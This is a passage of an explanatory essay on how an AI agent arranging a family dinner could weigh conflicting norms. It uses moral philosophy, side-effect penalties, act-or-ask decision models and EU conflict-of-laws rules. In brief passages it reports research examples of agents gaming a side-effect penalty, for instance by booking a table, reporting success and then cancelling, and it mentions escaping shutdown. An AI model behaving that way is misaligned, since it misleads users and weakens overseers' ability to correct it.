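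Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that other people's commitments create such duties. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only a flag and has asked residents, by leaflet, to stand to attention. The neighbour is sincere and complying would take little effort, but Nieswandt sees no duty to do so, and she asks why a conviction should create one by being part of a social convention. She also finds the conditions too vague to guide anyone. Standing for a national anthem takes a pacifist almost no effort but may go against the pacifist's conscience, and Valentini gives no way to decide whether that burden is too great. Adams draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to question the search for one general obligation behind all the local ones, since people can have reasons that are neither obligations nor mere inclinations.

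These objections make little difference to the late message, because the guest's lost sleep is reason enough to wait. They matter more for actions that nobody would notice, which software makes easy. If Valentini is right, the cousin has a complaint when the agent borrows the cousin's €60 overnight, even if it returns all the money. Otherwise, the main objection is the risk that the agent fails to return it.

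### Moral rules and conventional rules

Some rules seem not to depend on custom. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to test whether children can tell these rules from conventional ones, using a procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. A researcher tells a child about someone who hits a classmate or wears pyjamas to school, then asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school allowed it, and whether it would be wrong somewhere else. The researcher classifies the judgement as moral if the child says the act would be wrong regardless, and as conventional if the answer depends on the place and the authorities. Most children make the distinction by their fourth birthday. They typically say that hitting is wrong because it hurts people, and explain conventional rules by citing things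 such as what others expect or the threat of punishment.

Later research has made the line between moral and conventional rules less clear, which makes it harder for developers to fix the moral rules everywhere and let the conventional ones vary by country. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues asked people in a Hindu temple community in Bhubaneswar, India, and people living near the University of Chicago about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong, while the Indians considered it a serious offence and seemed to treat it as a moral one. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, which might lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit.

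Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore chose acts they considered harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, and asked participants whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, a relatively poor city in Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral wrongs than people in Philadelphia were, but social class made a much bigger difference than location. Turiel had asked whether an authority could permit the act, whereas Haidt's team asked whether the person deserved punishment. Two newer studies by Berniūnas and colleagues kept closer to Turiel's questions and used acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants still judged many acts they considered harmless to be wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities said.

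People's answers also departed sharply from Turiel's pattern when Kelly and Stich (2007) and, later, Daniel Fessler and colleagues asked about plainly harmful acts from adult life, such as whipping and slavery, instead of schoolyard wrongs. Other researchers dispute the methods of both studies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open. It also warns against confusing a moral judgement with a correct one, since someone can sincerely believe that widows everywhere should avoid fish and be mistaken.

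Nobody seems to have put the dinner's four questions to Turiel's test. Each probably combines a widely shared concern with a custom that gives it content:

| | What custom can settle | What would still matter if the custom changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paying from the shared account | whether relatives may draw on it without asking | leaving the cousin unable to pay the rent |
| Telling the restaurant about the diabetes | who ordinarily hears about an illness | exposing the relative to ridicule or discrimination |
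| Writing late | the hour after which a message is rude | depriving people of sleep they need |
| Accepting for the silent guest | who may answer for a family | making someone pay for a dinner they never agreed to attend |

Researchers in Turiel's tradition treat stealing as a clear moral wrong, but whether paying the deposit counts as stealing depends partly on the family's custom.

### Norms that some members have reason to reject

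Suppose a husband asks the agent to search his wife's messages for evenings when she is free. They live where most people think a husband may read his wife's messages but a wife may not read her husband's. The wife may say she supports this norm, but Valentini would ask whether she would still support it on reflection and if there were no penalties for breaking it. The norm also seems to fail the permissibility condition, because it gives husbands a privilege based on rank, much like the caste norms that Valentini rejects. These objections don't apply to a couple who freely agree to read each other's messages.

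Someone can defend the norm without concluding that the agent should search the messages. The norm permits the husband to read them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to read them for him, and he can ask his wife which evenings suit her. If she has told the agent that he may look, the agent has much better grounds to search, though it can't tell whether she felt able to refuse. In either case, the friends who wrote to her haven't agreed to have their messages read.

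In another family, everyone lets the eldest brother answer invitations. Most of the adults privately dislike the custom, but each thinks the others want it, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance. Valentini argues that if nobody believes in a requirement, the norm is an illusion that disappears once people learn what the others think. An agent that only watched the family's behaviour would miss this, but it could find out by asking Whiting and Watts's two questions, about a person's own view and about other people's.

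The agent still shouldn't announce what it has found. It may know the sister's opinion only from a private message, and her brother may punish her for a breach even if nobody else believes in the rule. The agent can leave it to the family to discuss the custom. If a third of the relatives do support the brother's role, it is unclear whether the norm exists, because Valentini does not say how many supporters a norm needs.

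Valentini thinks a society may ask refugees to follow its norms within moral limits, partly because common rules are public and practical. But refugees have commitments too, and she thinks those who give up a great deal to fit in suffer a wrong, which others should reduce where they reasonably can. The same reasoning applies to other minorities, such as a guest who keeps the Sabbath in a country where families usually dine out on Friday evening. One reason to default to local norms is that it is hard to learn what each person cares about, but an agent can ask all twelve guests at once. Asking takes some of their time and intrudes on their privacy, but the agent may find that Sunday suits everyone.

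A minority can also contain people who reject its norms, whom political philosophers call internal minorities. Suppose a guest tells the agent that women in his community don't sit with men from outside the family. If the agent follows this norm when it arranges the table, it may respect his culture but go against the wishes of his adult daughter, who would rather sit with her friends. The agent can seat him where he likes, but it should ask her where she wants to sit.

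### Who speaks for a group

The father might claim to speak for his community, but so might a religious leader, a survey majority or his daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for relativists. People belong to several groups at once, such as a religion and a nation, and these may disagree. There is no objective way to tell which group's standards count, so choosing one is already a moral decision.

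Harman has suggested elsewhere that some moral demands rest on implicit agreements. But a few powerful people may have set the terms, and others may have accepted them only because refusing was dangerous. A dissident could reasonably deny that such an agreement has moral authority. The same doubt applies to spokesmen, because those who disagree with them may be the least able to contradict them in public.

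How far an agent should rely on a spokesman therefore depends on the question. A father is a good source on when the family usually eats, since his relatives gain little by hiding any disagreement and can easily correct him, but not on whether his wife minds him reading her messages.

### The best replies

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports the complaint that relativists have no basis for criticising their own culture. A relativist can reply that a society's basic standards may condemn things that most of its members accept. Americans who opposed slavery before the Civil War could appeal to values that other Americans already held. Likewise, the wife could argue that her husband's own belief in respect between spouses rules out reading her messages. This reply fails if the society's basic standards favour the husband. If he also made no mistake in accepting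 them, then under Harman's theory, outsiders could oppose him but could not say that he morally ought to stop.

A universalist can accept almost all the variety in customs as different ways of applying the same principles, and can also condemn a society's norm without claiming a right to interfere. It is harder to say which principles are universal, since followers of Kant and Aristotle disagree about that. It is also unclear whether a shared minimum, such as the "hypernorms" of business ethics, could decide real cases.

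Pluralists hold that several values are genuine and can conflict. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality are objective but have no common measure. On this view, a family that gives up some privacy for closeness and one that does the opposite may both be pursuing something good. With limits like Wong's, an agent could adapt to either family without accepting every norm it meets. But when family members disagree about a choice those limits leave open, the pluralist still has to say who decides.

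Wong answers that any adequate morality must value accommodation, which includes learning from opponents, compromising with them and avoiding coercion. He derives this from the universal part of his theory, so it would not persuade someone who accepts only the relativist part. In earlier work he proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify doing so to them if they were rational and well informed. An agent that declines to search the wife's messages hardly interferes with the husband, who can still ask her about her evenings. If the agent told her about his request, it would be intervening in their marriage and would need a much stronger reason, such as evidence that she is in danger.

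## Doing less, or asking first

An agent that cannot tell whose norm applies could disturb people as little as possible, so that nobody has much to object to, or ask before it does anything doubtful. OpenAI's Model Spec already tells models to minimise side effects and to stop for approval at agreed points. Both habits help, but the agent still has to consider whose norms matter. It can't judge which of two actions disturbs people less without some idea of what they care about. If it decides to ask, it also needs some idea of whose answer counts.

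### From lists of rules to penalties

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software agent that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule names something the agent must never cause, such as the loss of a file with no backup, and it overrides the user's orders. A "restore" rule names something the agent should return to its earlier state when it finishes, such as a compressed file it had to expand to read, and it gives way to the user's orders.

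Weld and Etzioni doubted that engineers could make agents safe by designing each reaction by hand, partly because they would have to redo the work for every user with a different notion of harm. A list of rules has much the same problem, since two families would write different lists. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small simulated worlds for testing agents, adds that such lists take a lot of labour to write and break easily.

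Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, looked for something more general. In their example, a robot carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can forbid breaking vases but can't list everything else the robot should leave undisturbed. They suggested that the designer really wants the robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They proposed penalising change in general, reasoning that the world may already reflect what people want, so a random change will probably make it worse. That assumption is good for furniture but weaker for customs, because a family's customs may reflect the eldest brother's wishes much better than his sister's.

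### One penalty, worked through

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into a formula. At each step the agent receives r − β × d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures the side effects and β sets how much they count. The measure is

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

S is the set of all states the world could be in, and |S| is the number of those states. The current state is x, and b is the baseline state that the agent compares it with. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 (it can't) to 1. The sum Σ runs over every s in S, and the "max" means that only losses of reachability count. So d is the average amount by which the agent has made states harder to reach.

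A simplified version of the dinner has two facts, whether there is a booking and whether the restaurant knows about the diabetes, which gives four states. Suppose R is 1 for any state the agent can still reach, and the baseline is doing nothing, which leaves all four reachable. Once the agent has told the restaurant, it can't return to the two states where the restaurant doesn't know, so d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If it books a table that it can cancel, all four states stay reachable and d = 0. The agent would therefore book freely and be careful about sharing the diagnosis, which is sensible.

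Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent when an action changes how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Designers hardly need to choose these goals. In one simulated world, five random ones were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, presumably because a stuck crate gets in the way of many goals. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that gained by escaping shutdown would be hard to correct.

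### The judgements inside the formula

A designer who uses such a penalty still has to choose a baseline, decide which facts make up a state and set the weights. The baseline alone can cause strange behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant with a conveyor belt. When the penalty compared each new state with the starting state, the agent took a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because nobody can restore eaten sushi. When the penalty instead compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent that earned its reward by saving a vase from the belt then put it back to break. At the dinner, an agent with this baseline would book the table, report success and cancel. A third baseline, which compares each step with doing nothing at that step only, avoided both mistakes.

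Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. Norms differ on how this happens. Suppose the host in one family always rings the guests the evening before a visit. The call is a disturbance if the baseline is silence, but skipping it is a disturbance if the baseline is what the family expects.

The choice of facts matters as much. In the example above, waking a guest's baby adds nothing to d, because neither fact concerns sleep. Adding "the baby is asleep" doesn't help, since the baby will fall asleep again. The designer would have to include something like "the parents slept through Friday night", but would think to do so only if they already considered lost sleep important. R also measures what the *agent* can reach, so a payment from the cousin's account could leave the cousin with fewer options and the agent with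 as many as before.

The formula weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states far more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The weights would then depend on who gives the feedback. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. An agent that measured its impact by counting messages would make the same error if it put the relative's diagnosis in one group message to avoid sending twelve private ones.

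The overall weight β is also hard to set, because the agent does nothing if it is too high and the penalty has no effect if it is too low. A designer might start high and lower β until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm.

### Counting other people's interests

Amodei and colleagues had already noted that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and that the real concern is harm to others. An agent can account for this by imagining itself in other people's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) does so by projecting some of the agent's own rewards onto others. This works when people want the same things, but it would fail if a user likes late messages and their guests don't.

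*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the agent estimates of how good each outcome would be for other people, and "caring coefficients" that set how much each person counts. In one example, a walker loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if someone treads on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice no weight cuts through her garden. With a coefficient of 1 it walks round, and with 10 it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer path.

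They offer several ways to combine people's interests, which lead to different choices about the dinner. If the agent maximises the average, it may send a late message that suits eleven guests but wakes the twelfth's baby. If it protects whoever would fare worst, it waits, but a single guest who hated all messages could stop it from writing to anyone. A third version penalises losses and gives no credit for gains, so the agent has no reason to do unrequested favours.

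In a later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent serving people with differing values need not conform to their norms. They regard norms as useful tools or by-products, and think the agent should care about people's welfare and their ability to pursue their own goals. This improves on counting changes to the furniture. But an agent that looked only at outcomes would see no harm in borrowing €60 from the cousin overnight and returning it unnoticed, though Valentini would call that a wrong. The agent could include the cousin's dislike of secret borrowing in its estimates, but it would first have to learn about that dislike, and norms are the obvious source.

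Since 2025, research on these penalties has turned to controlling how strict they are. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with a formal guarantee about how often violations occur, though somebody still has to define a violation. A cruder, automatic check is already in everyday use in Anthropic's programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how it aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Programmers can get a lot done within those limits, but arranging a dinner consists almost entirely of actions directed at other people, so a check that blocked them all would stop the task.

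### When doing nothing does harm

Most of these penalties treat inaction as safe. Lindner and colleagues give the clear counterexample of an agent that stops steering while driving a car on a motorway. Weld and Etzioni also recognised that inaction can be dangerous. They considered agents that would step in to stop people from harming themselves, but expected users to find this extremely annoying.

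At the dinner, the harm from holding back is less obvious. If the agent tells the restaurant nothing, the relative may get a dessert they can't eat. If a guest asks on Saturday whether she may bring her mother, and the agent leaves the question for the user to answer on Monday, she may take the silence as a refusal. How soon she expects an answer depends on her family and on who is asking. A short reply saying that the user will answer on Monday commits nobody to anything and would probably satisfy most people.

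Joan Miller's Indian participants saw even a minor failure to help as a moral matter. People who share that view would think an agent that kept out of the way had broken a norm, so a rule of least disruption isn't neutral between cultures or between relatives.

### Act, ask or refrain

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a program could choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to put an appointment in the calendar. If the probability was high, it acted; if medium, it asked; if low, it left the user alone. The method weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and it also works when the uncertainty is about whether other people would accept an action.

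In this invented example, an act is worth 2 if people accept it and −5 if they don't. Refraining is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.5, and the agent then acts only if the answer is yes. Let p be the acceptance rate, which is also the chance that a person would accept the act if the agent knows nothing else about them.

- Acting is worth 2p − 5(1 − p) = 7p − 5 on average.
- Asking is worth 2p − 0.5.
- Refraining is worth 0.

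Acting beats asking when 7p − 5 is greater than 2p − 0.5, which means p above 0.9. Asking beats refraining when p is above 0.25. Now suppose that 95% of the user's community would accept a certain act, along with 60% of people worldwide and 20% of people like those it affects:

| Population | p | Act | Ask | Refrain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's community | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0 | act |
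| Everyone | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | ask |
| People like those affected | 0.20 | −3.60 | −0.10 | 0 | refrain |

The act and its consequences are the same in every row. An agent that calculated perfectly would act, ask first or refrain depending on which population its developer had in mind, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing one population over another.

Setting the value of refraining at zero is also a judgement. Suppose the people who would have accepted the act were expecting it, and that letting them down has a value of −1. Refraining then has an expected value of −p, and asking is better than refraining whenever p is above about 0.17. In the last row, the agent should now ask.

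### Whom to ask

The model assumes that the answer settles whether the act is acceptable. This is true if the agent asks the person whose acceptance is in doubt. Agents normally ask their users, which is right when the question concerns the user's own money, time or taste. The Americans' overestimates of agreement about ownership suggest that the user's answer is less reliable when the question is what the cousin would accept.

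In an extreme case, the user says "go ahead" nine times out of ten, whatever the cousin thinks. With p at 0.6, asking the user is worth 0.9 × (7 × 0.6 − 5) − 0.5 = −1.22. This is worse than acting without asking anyone (−0.8), because the agent loses 0.5 by asking, learns nothing about the cousin's view, and then usually acts anyway when it would do better to refrain.

The agent has to ask the user before it checks with the cousin, since the user may have reasons to keep the cousin out of it. If each question takes 0.5 off the payoff and the user agrees, asking both is worth 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is still better than refraining. If the user refuses, the agent has at least learned that the cousin might not consent.

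### Approving without reading

A user may well approve whatever an agent asks to do. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had an outside firm run a study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

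Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the automatic check would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The check also can't replace asking about norms. A program can recognise a command that wipes a disk without knowing anything about the user's family, but it would need that knowledge to judge whether a cousin would mind.

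Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits, which suggests that people look harder at a whole plan, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. An agent arranging the dinner would probably learn more from one message that lists the account, the dietary note, the hour of writing and the guest who hasn't replied than from thirty requests to press "OK".

Asking less can also produce better results. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that asks only when it expects the answer to improve the outcome enough to justify the question. In one test, it satisfied 56–59% of people's preferences, about 6% more than an assistant that always asked. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

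Several agents may also compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay as separate burdens. In its model, an agent that lacks a detail can search old records, ask, or work on other parts of the task. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. The paper's method for coordinating the agents' questions cut the total burden by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules.

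Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the user's old messages show whether the cousin minds, and that each search finds such a message half the time if it exists. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the chance of success is 25% on the first search, 17% on the second and 10% on the third, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask. They weigh the computing and tool use that each search requires. When the records are a family's messages, each search also intrudes on the people who wrote them, which is a reason to ask sooner.

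### Questions that cost more than time

Asking can itself do harm. A relative who is asked "May I tell the restaurant about your diabetes?" learns that the user's software has been reading about it. The cousin may infer from "Can we use the shared account?" that the user is short of money. Asking can also pressure people. A cousin who would have minded the payment may find it awkward to refuse €60 for a family dinner, and a yes given out of politeness makes the payment look more acceptable than it was.

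In the model, these harms increase the penalty for asking. Above a penalty of about 1.43, asking is not the best choice at any acceptance rate. At 1.5, the agent in the middle row of the table should refrain instead of asking. But the penalty depends on norms that the agent may not know, because a question that seems considerate in one family can seem cold or suspicious in another. The agent would also need an acceptance rate for the question itself, and asking permission to ask would raise the same problem again.

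Wording a question well often helps more than making better estimates. The agent can ask all the guests, "Is there anything the kitchen should know?" The relative can then mention the diabetes, ask for a dessert without sugar or say nothing, and the question reveals nothing about anyone. If a message offers two ways to pay and lists the user's own account first, the cousin can more easily choose the user's account. The agent should also ask while the answer can still change what it does, so it should ask about the account before paying the deposit.

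### Steps that someone can undo

Asking matters less when people can easily reverse an action. If an unwelcome act scores −1 instead of −5, acting is worth 3p − 1 and beats asking when p is above 0.5. An agent using the worldwide figure of 0.6 would then go ahead, but one using the affected people's 0.2 would still refrain. Weld and Etzioni observed that most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, so cleaning up is usually easy there. An agent can choose a reversible action, such as saving a draft, scheduling a message for the morning so that the user can stop it, or having the restaurant hold a table without a deposit.

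Reversible steps may still inconvenience other people. A restaurant that holds a table may turn away other diners, and a cousin who has to claim back €60 is doing work that nobody asked them about. An agent can delete a message from a chat, but the guest may already have read it. People can also undo only what they know about, so a payment from the shared account is reversible for the cousin only if the agent tells them about it while the restaurant will still give a refund.

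## Rules for choosing between conflicting norms

An agent that knew everyone's norms about shared accounts would still need a rule for choosing between them when the user's and the cousin's differ. Seven rules are obvious candidates. The agent could follow the norms of the user, the developer, the affected party, the place where the effect falls, or the majority of people worldwide. It could also follow the strictest norm that any of these people hold, or keep to norms that everyone involved can accept.

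In the field of conflict of laws, judges face a similar choice when a dispute involves more than one country. They look for a connecting factor, such as where the damage occurred or where the parties live, that ties the case to one country's law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, sets connecting factors for harm outside contracts, and courts in every member state except Denmark apply them. Rome II does not cover violations of privacy or obligations that arise from family relationships, so no court would use it to decide whether the restaurant may be told about the diabetes. But the EU gives reasons for its choices, and several of them apply to norms as well as laws.

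### The user's norms

Users can expect an agent to do a task their way, just as they would expect a brother to book a table their way. They answer to their family for what the agent does, and they usually know the family far better than the developer does. When only the user's own money, time or taste is at stake, nobody else's norms seem relevant.

These need not be the norms of the user's country. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which presents a system that generates cultural norms to guide a model's advice, warns against treating a common practice as an obligation. It recommends that users be able to contest a norm or decline advice based on it. A user who dislikes their country's hosting customs could therefore tell the agent to ignore them. The cousin can't do this, because the agent isn't advising the cousin.

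An agent that follows only the user's norms will spend the cousin's money if the user thinks family money is for everyone. Under Rome II, which guards against a similar problem, people in a dispute may choose which law governs it, but their choice cannot harm the rights of third parties. They can normally choose only after the harm has happened. To protect weaker parties, the EU allows an earlier choice only if everyone involved is acting commercially and has negotiated freely. By analogy, the scope of autonomy that a user agrees with an agent can establish the user's permission but not the cousin's.

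A defender of the user's norms could reply that the cousin can complain to the user, as people do when a human helper oversteps, but that requires the cousin to find out and be in a position to complain. The reply also overlooks that human helpers can raise concerns before they act. A brother asked to pay from the shared account might ask, "Shouldn't we tell her first?" An agent with no norms except the user's would never raise the question.

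### The developer's norms

A single set of defaults is easier to test, publish and correct than thousands of local ones. It also makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong, and users can't change the defaults by claiming a custom that doesn't exist.

The objection to letting the developer choose the norms is that a few employees would be deciding for everyone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that building a single moral doctrine into powerful technology could lead to domination, even if the doctrine were true. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about what matters, so evidence and argument would not persuade everyone, and the developer would be imposing its view on the rest.

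Developers can answer that they have to write some default, since even an instruction to follow local custom or obey the user is a rule they chose. But they can limit how much they decide. A developer could require the agent to tell people about payments that affect them, prefer steps they can undo and refuse a short list of serious wrongs, without deciding when families go to bed. Even these requirements would suit some families better than others, but they leave more for families to settle.

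### The affected party's norms

There is a strong case for asking what the guests would accept, because they are the ones who lose sleep. They gave the agent no instructions and may have no other protection. This rule also serves minorities better than a national average does, since it considers the norms of a guest who keeps the Sabbath instead of averaging them with those of several million compatriots.

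The agent often doesn't know what the affected party thinks. In *Deliberative Business Ethics*, Burg points out that outsiders may be unable to understand a society's norms, and suggests that managers abroad can work out with the people affected what to do. An agent can do this on a small scale by asking a guest when it may write to them.

Rome II offers a way to limit what the agent must know. Someone injured by a faulty product can usually rely on the law of the country where they live, provided the product was sold there. But if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen sales of that product, or a similar one, in that country, a court applies the law of the manufacturer's own country. A similar rule could require an agent to follow a guest's unusual norm only if the agent had some way to learn about it. If a guest had secretly flown abroad and the agent wrote to them at what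 it thought was noon, the user would then not be at fault.

One guest who hated all messages could also stop the agent from inviting anyone, unless each guest's norms apply only to messages sent to their own phone.

### The norms of the place

Under Rome II's general rule, a court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the harmful act took place elsewhere. The European Union justifies this as a fair balance between the person who may be liable and the person who was harmed. Both can work out in advance which law will apply. By the same principle, a message sent from country A to a sleeping guest in country B falls under B's norms.

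The rule has two exceptions. If both people live in the same country, the court applies that country's law. If the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, for example through an existing relationship between the two people, the court applies that country's law. In either case, the court still takes account of the rules of conduct where the act took place. If one German injures another on an English road, German law may govern the compensation, but a judge would consider the English speed limit when deciding whether the driver was careless. Similarly, two friends from A who travel to B may owe each other what friends owe each other in A, but they should still follow B's norm of keeping quiet in hotels after ten.

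Different connecting factors apply when someone acts in another person's affairs without authority, as the agent would if it accepted for the silent guest. The court looks first for an existing relationship closely connected with the matter and then for a shared country of residence. If it finds neither, it normally applies the law of the country where the person acted. This works for a neighbour who repairs a roof, because the neighbour acts where the roof is, but it makes little sense for an agent that may run on a server in a country nobody in the family has visited.

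Deferring to other people's norms can also create a loop. Suppose people in A think a host should adapt to the guests, and people in B think guests should adapt to the host. An agent that starts from A's norms would defer to B's, and under B's norms it would defer back to A's. Lawyers call this problem *renvoi*. Under Rome II, courts avoid it by applying a country's ordinary rules and disregarding its rules about which country's law to use. An agent could likewise decide once whose norm about late messages to follow, but it would then lose the benefit of any leniency that people in B show to foreigners.

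The main objection to the rule is that people in the same place disagree. *Whose Norms?* reports 4,098 judgements by 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 scenarios in which a custom conflicted with someone's preference. Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. They may have known how varied their own country is, or those judging a foreign country may have shared a stereotype of it. Either explanation is a reason to distrust a confident statement of what "people in B" think.

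Valentini answers that local norms are usually the best public guide to what strangers care about. This argument still holds for the restaurant's staff, but it is weaker for relatives because the user could ask them.

### The majority and the strictest norm

Following the worldwide majority would count everyone equally and favour no company's customers. But it would let people decide who have nothing at stake. India and China have about 35% of the world's population. If 90% of people there accepted some use of family money and only 30% of people elsewhere did, the worldwide acceptance rate would be

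0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 30% = 51%.

The agent would go ahead in Peru, for example, even if most people there objected. The figures are invented, but any worldwide vote can go against local opinion in this way.

A better defence treats the majority's opinion as evidence instead of as an authority. If the agent knows nothing about the cousin, what most people accept is a reasonable first guess about what the cousin will accept. The agent should drop that guess as soon as it learns something more specific.

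Following the strictest norm is appealing because nobody can then complain that the agent did something their norms forbid. The EU's Rome II regulation allows something close to this for environmental damage. The injured person may choose between the law of the country where the damage occurred and that of the country where the pollution began, and so can pick whichever is harder on the polluter. The EU openly favours the injured person here because it wants a high level of environmental protection.

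As a general rule, however, following the strictest norm would often stop an agent from acting. Suppose 90% of people accept an action and twelve guests each have a veto. If their views are independent, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9^12, or about 28%. The strictest norm can also be unjust. A father who thinks women should not sit with men from outside the family has the strictest view about seating, so his daughter would have to sit where he wanted.

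Sometimes no norm is the strictest, so an agent can't satisfy them all by being more careful. For example, one family may think the host *must* warn the kitchen about a guest's diabetes, while another may think nobody outside the family should ever hear of it. Olson and colleagues' program handles conflicts between permissions and bans, but they leave the interaction of obligations with other norms to future work.

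One rule is to apply the strictest norm only to serious harm that nobody can undo. This rule would cover telling an employer about an illness, but probably not sending a polite message at ten o'clock at night.

### Norms that everyone involved can accept

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how people with different religions and philosophies could live under the same principles of justice. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles on a limited subject, each for their own reasons. Unlike a truce, it doesn't depend on neither side being strong enough to win. At the dinner, a guest who keeps the Sabbath, the parents of a baby and an aunt who cares about manners might all endorse a rule against messages on Friday night.

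Gabriel applies the idea to AI. A developer could align a system with the principles of justice that each society endorses. He thinks this is a reasonable start but gives three reasons why it isn't enough:

- A society can widely support a practice that is oppressive or harmful.
- Groups whose own principles are decent still come into conflict with one another.
- AI may be hard to divide up by country, just as the Internet has kept many of the same protocols despite governments' efforts to localise it.

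He therefore looks for principles with worldwide support, and considers human rights the most promising candidate because people have justified them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But rights that only forbid harm leave many choices open, and rights to goods such as health care, which give more guidance, have much less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects property, privacy and rest, which in a sense covers three of the dinner's four questions, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether half past ten is too late.

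Another possibility is to look for agreement among existing codes of AI ethics. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 such codes, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the codes differed on what these principles meant and whom they covered. For example, two people who favour fairness can disagree about whether it concerns only procedures or also who gains and who loses. Companies wrote the largest group of codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it might be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus about AI.

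It also matters whose acceptance counts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates written principles for AI models using a related idea from Rawls, that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone over whom it has authority. On any natural reading of this test, the cousin should count, because the agent's defaults decide what happens to the cousin's money even if the cousin has never used the agent.

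The most obvious difficulty is that there may be nothing everyone accepts. One reply is that the test concerns what people can *reasonably* accept, so a stubborn guest has no veto. But then somebody has to judge what is reasonable. A more practical reply is that the family only has to find one action that nobody minds, even if its members disagree on principles about property or privacy.

### The dinner under each rule

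Suppose the user lives in A and everyone else lives in B. The entries below for the user, the affected party, the place and the majority are invented. The developer's row is an interpretation of OpenAI's published rules, and the last two rows follow from the others.

| Whose norms | Paying from the shared account | Telling the restaurant about the diabetes | Writing at half past ten | Accepting for the silent guest |
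|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | pay | tell | write | accept |
| The developer's | pay only if the user has approved that account | ask for a suitable meal and leave out the diagnosis | wait | don't accept |
| The affected party's | ask the cousin | say nothing without the relative's permission | write only to guests who don't mind | don't accept |
| The place's | pay | tell | wait | accept, as relatives there answer for each other |
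| The worldwide majority's | ask the cousin | tell | write | don't accept |
| The strictest | ask the cousin | say nothing without the relative's permission | wait | don't accept |
| Acceptable to everyone | pay from the user's own account | ask all the guests whether the kitchen should know anything | write in the morning | hold a place and promise nothing |

The first six rules disagree about each of the four actions. Other invented norms would produce different disagreements, so the table doesn't show which rule is best. In this version, nobody's norms forbid the actions in the last row. An agent can often avoid choosing a rule by looking for an action that every rule permits.

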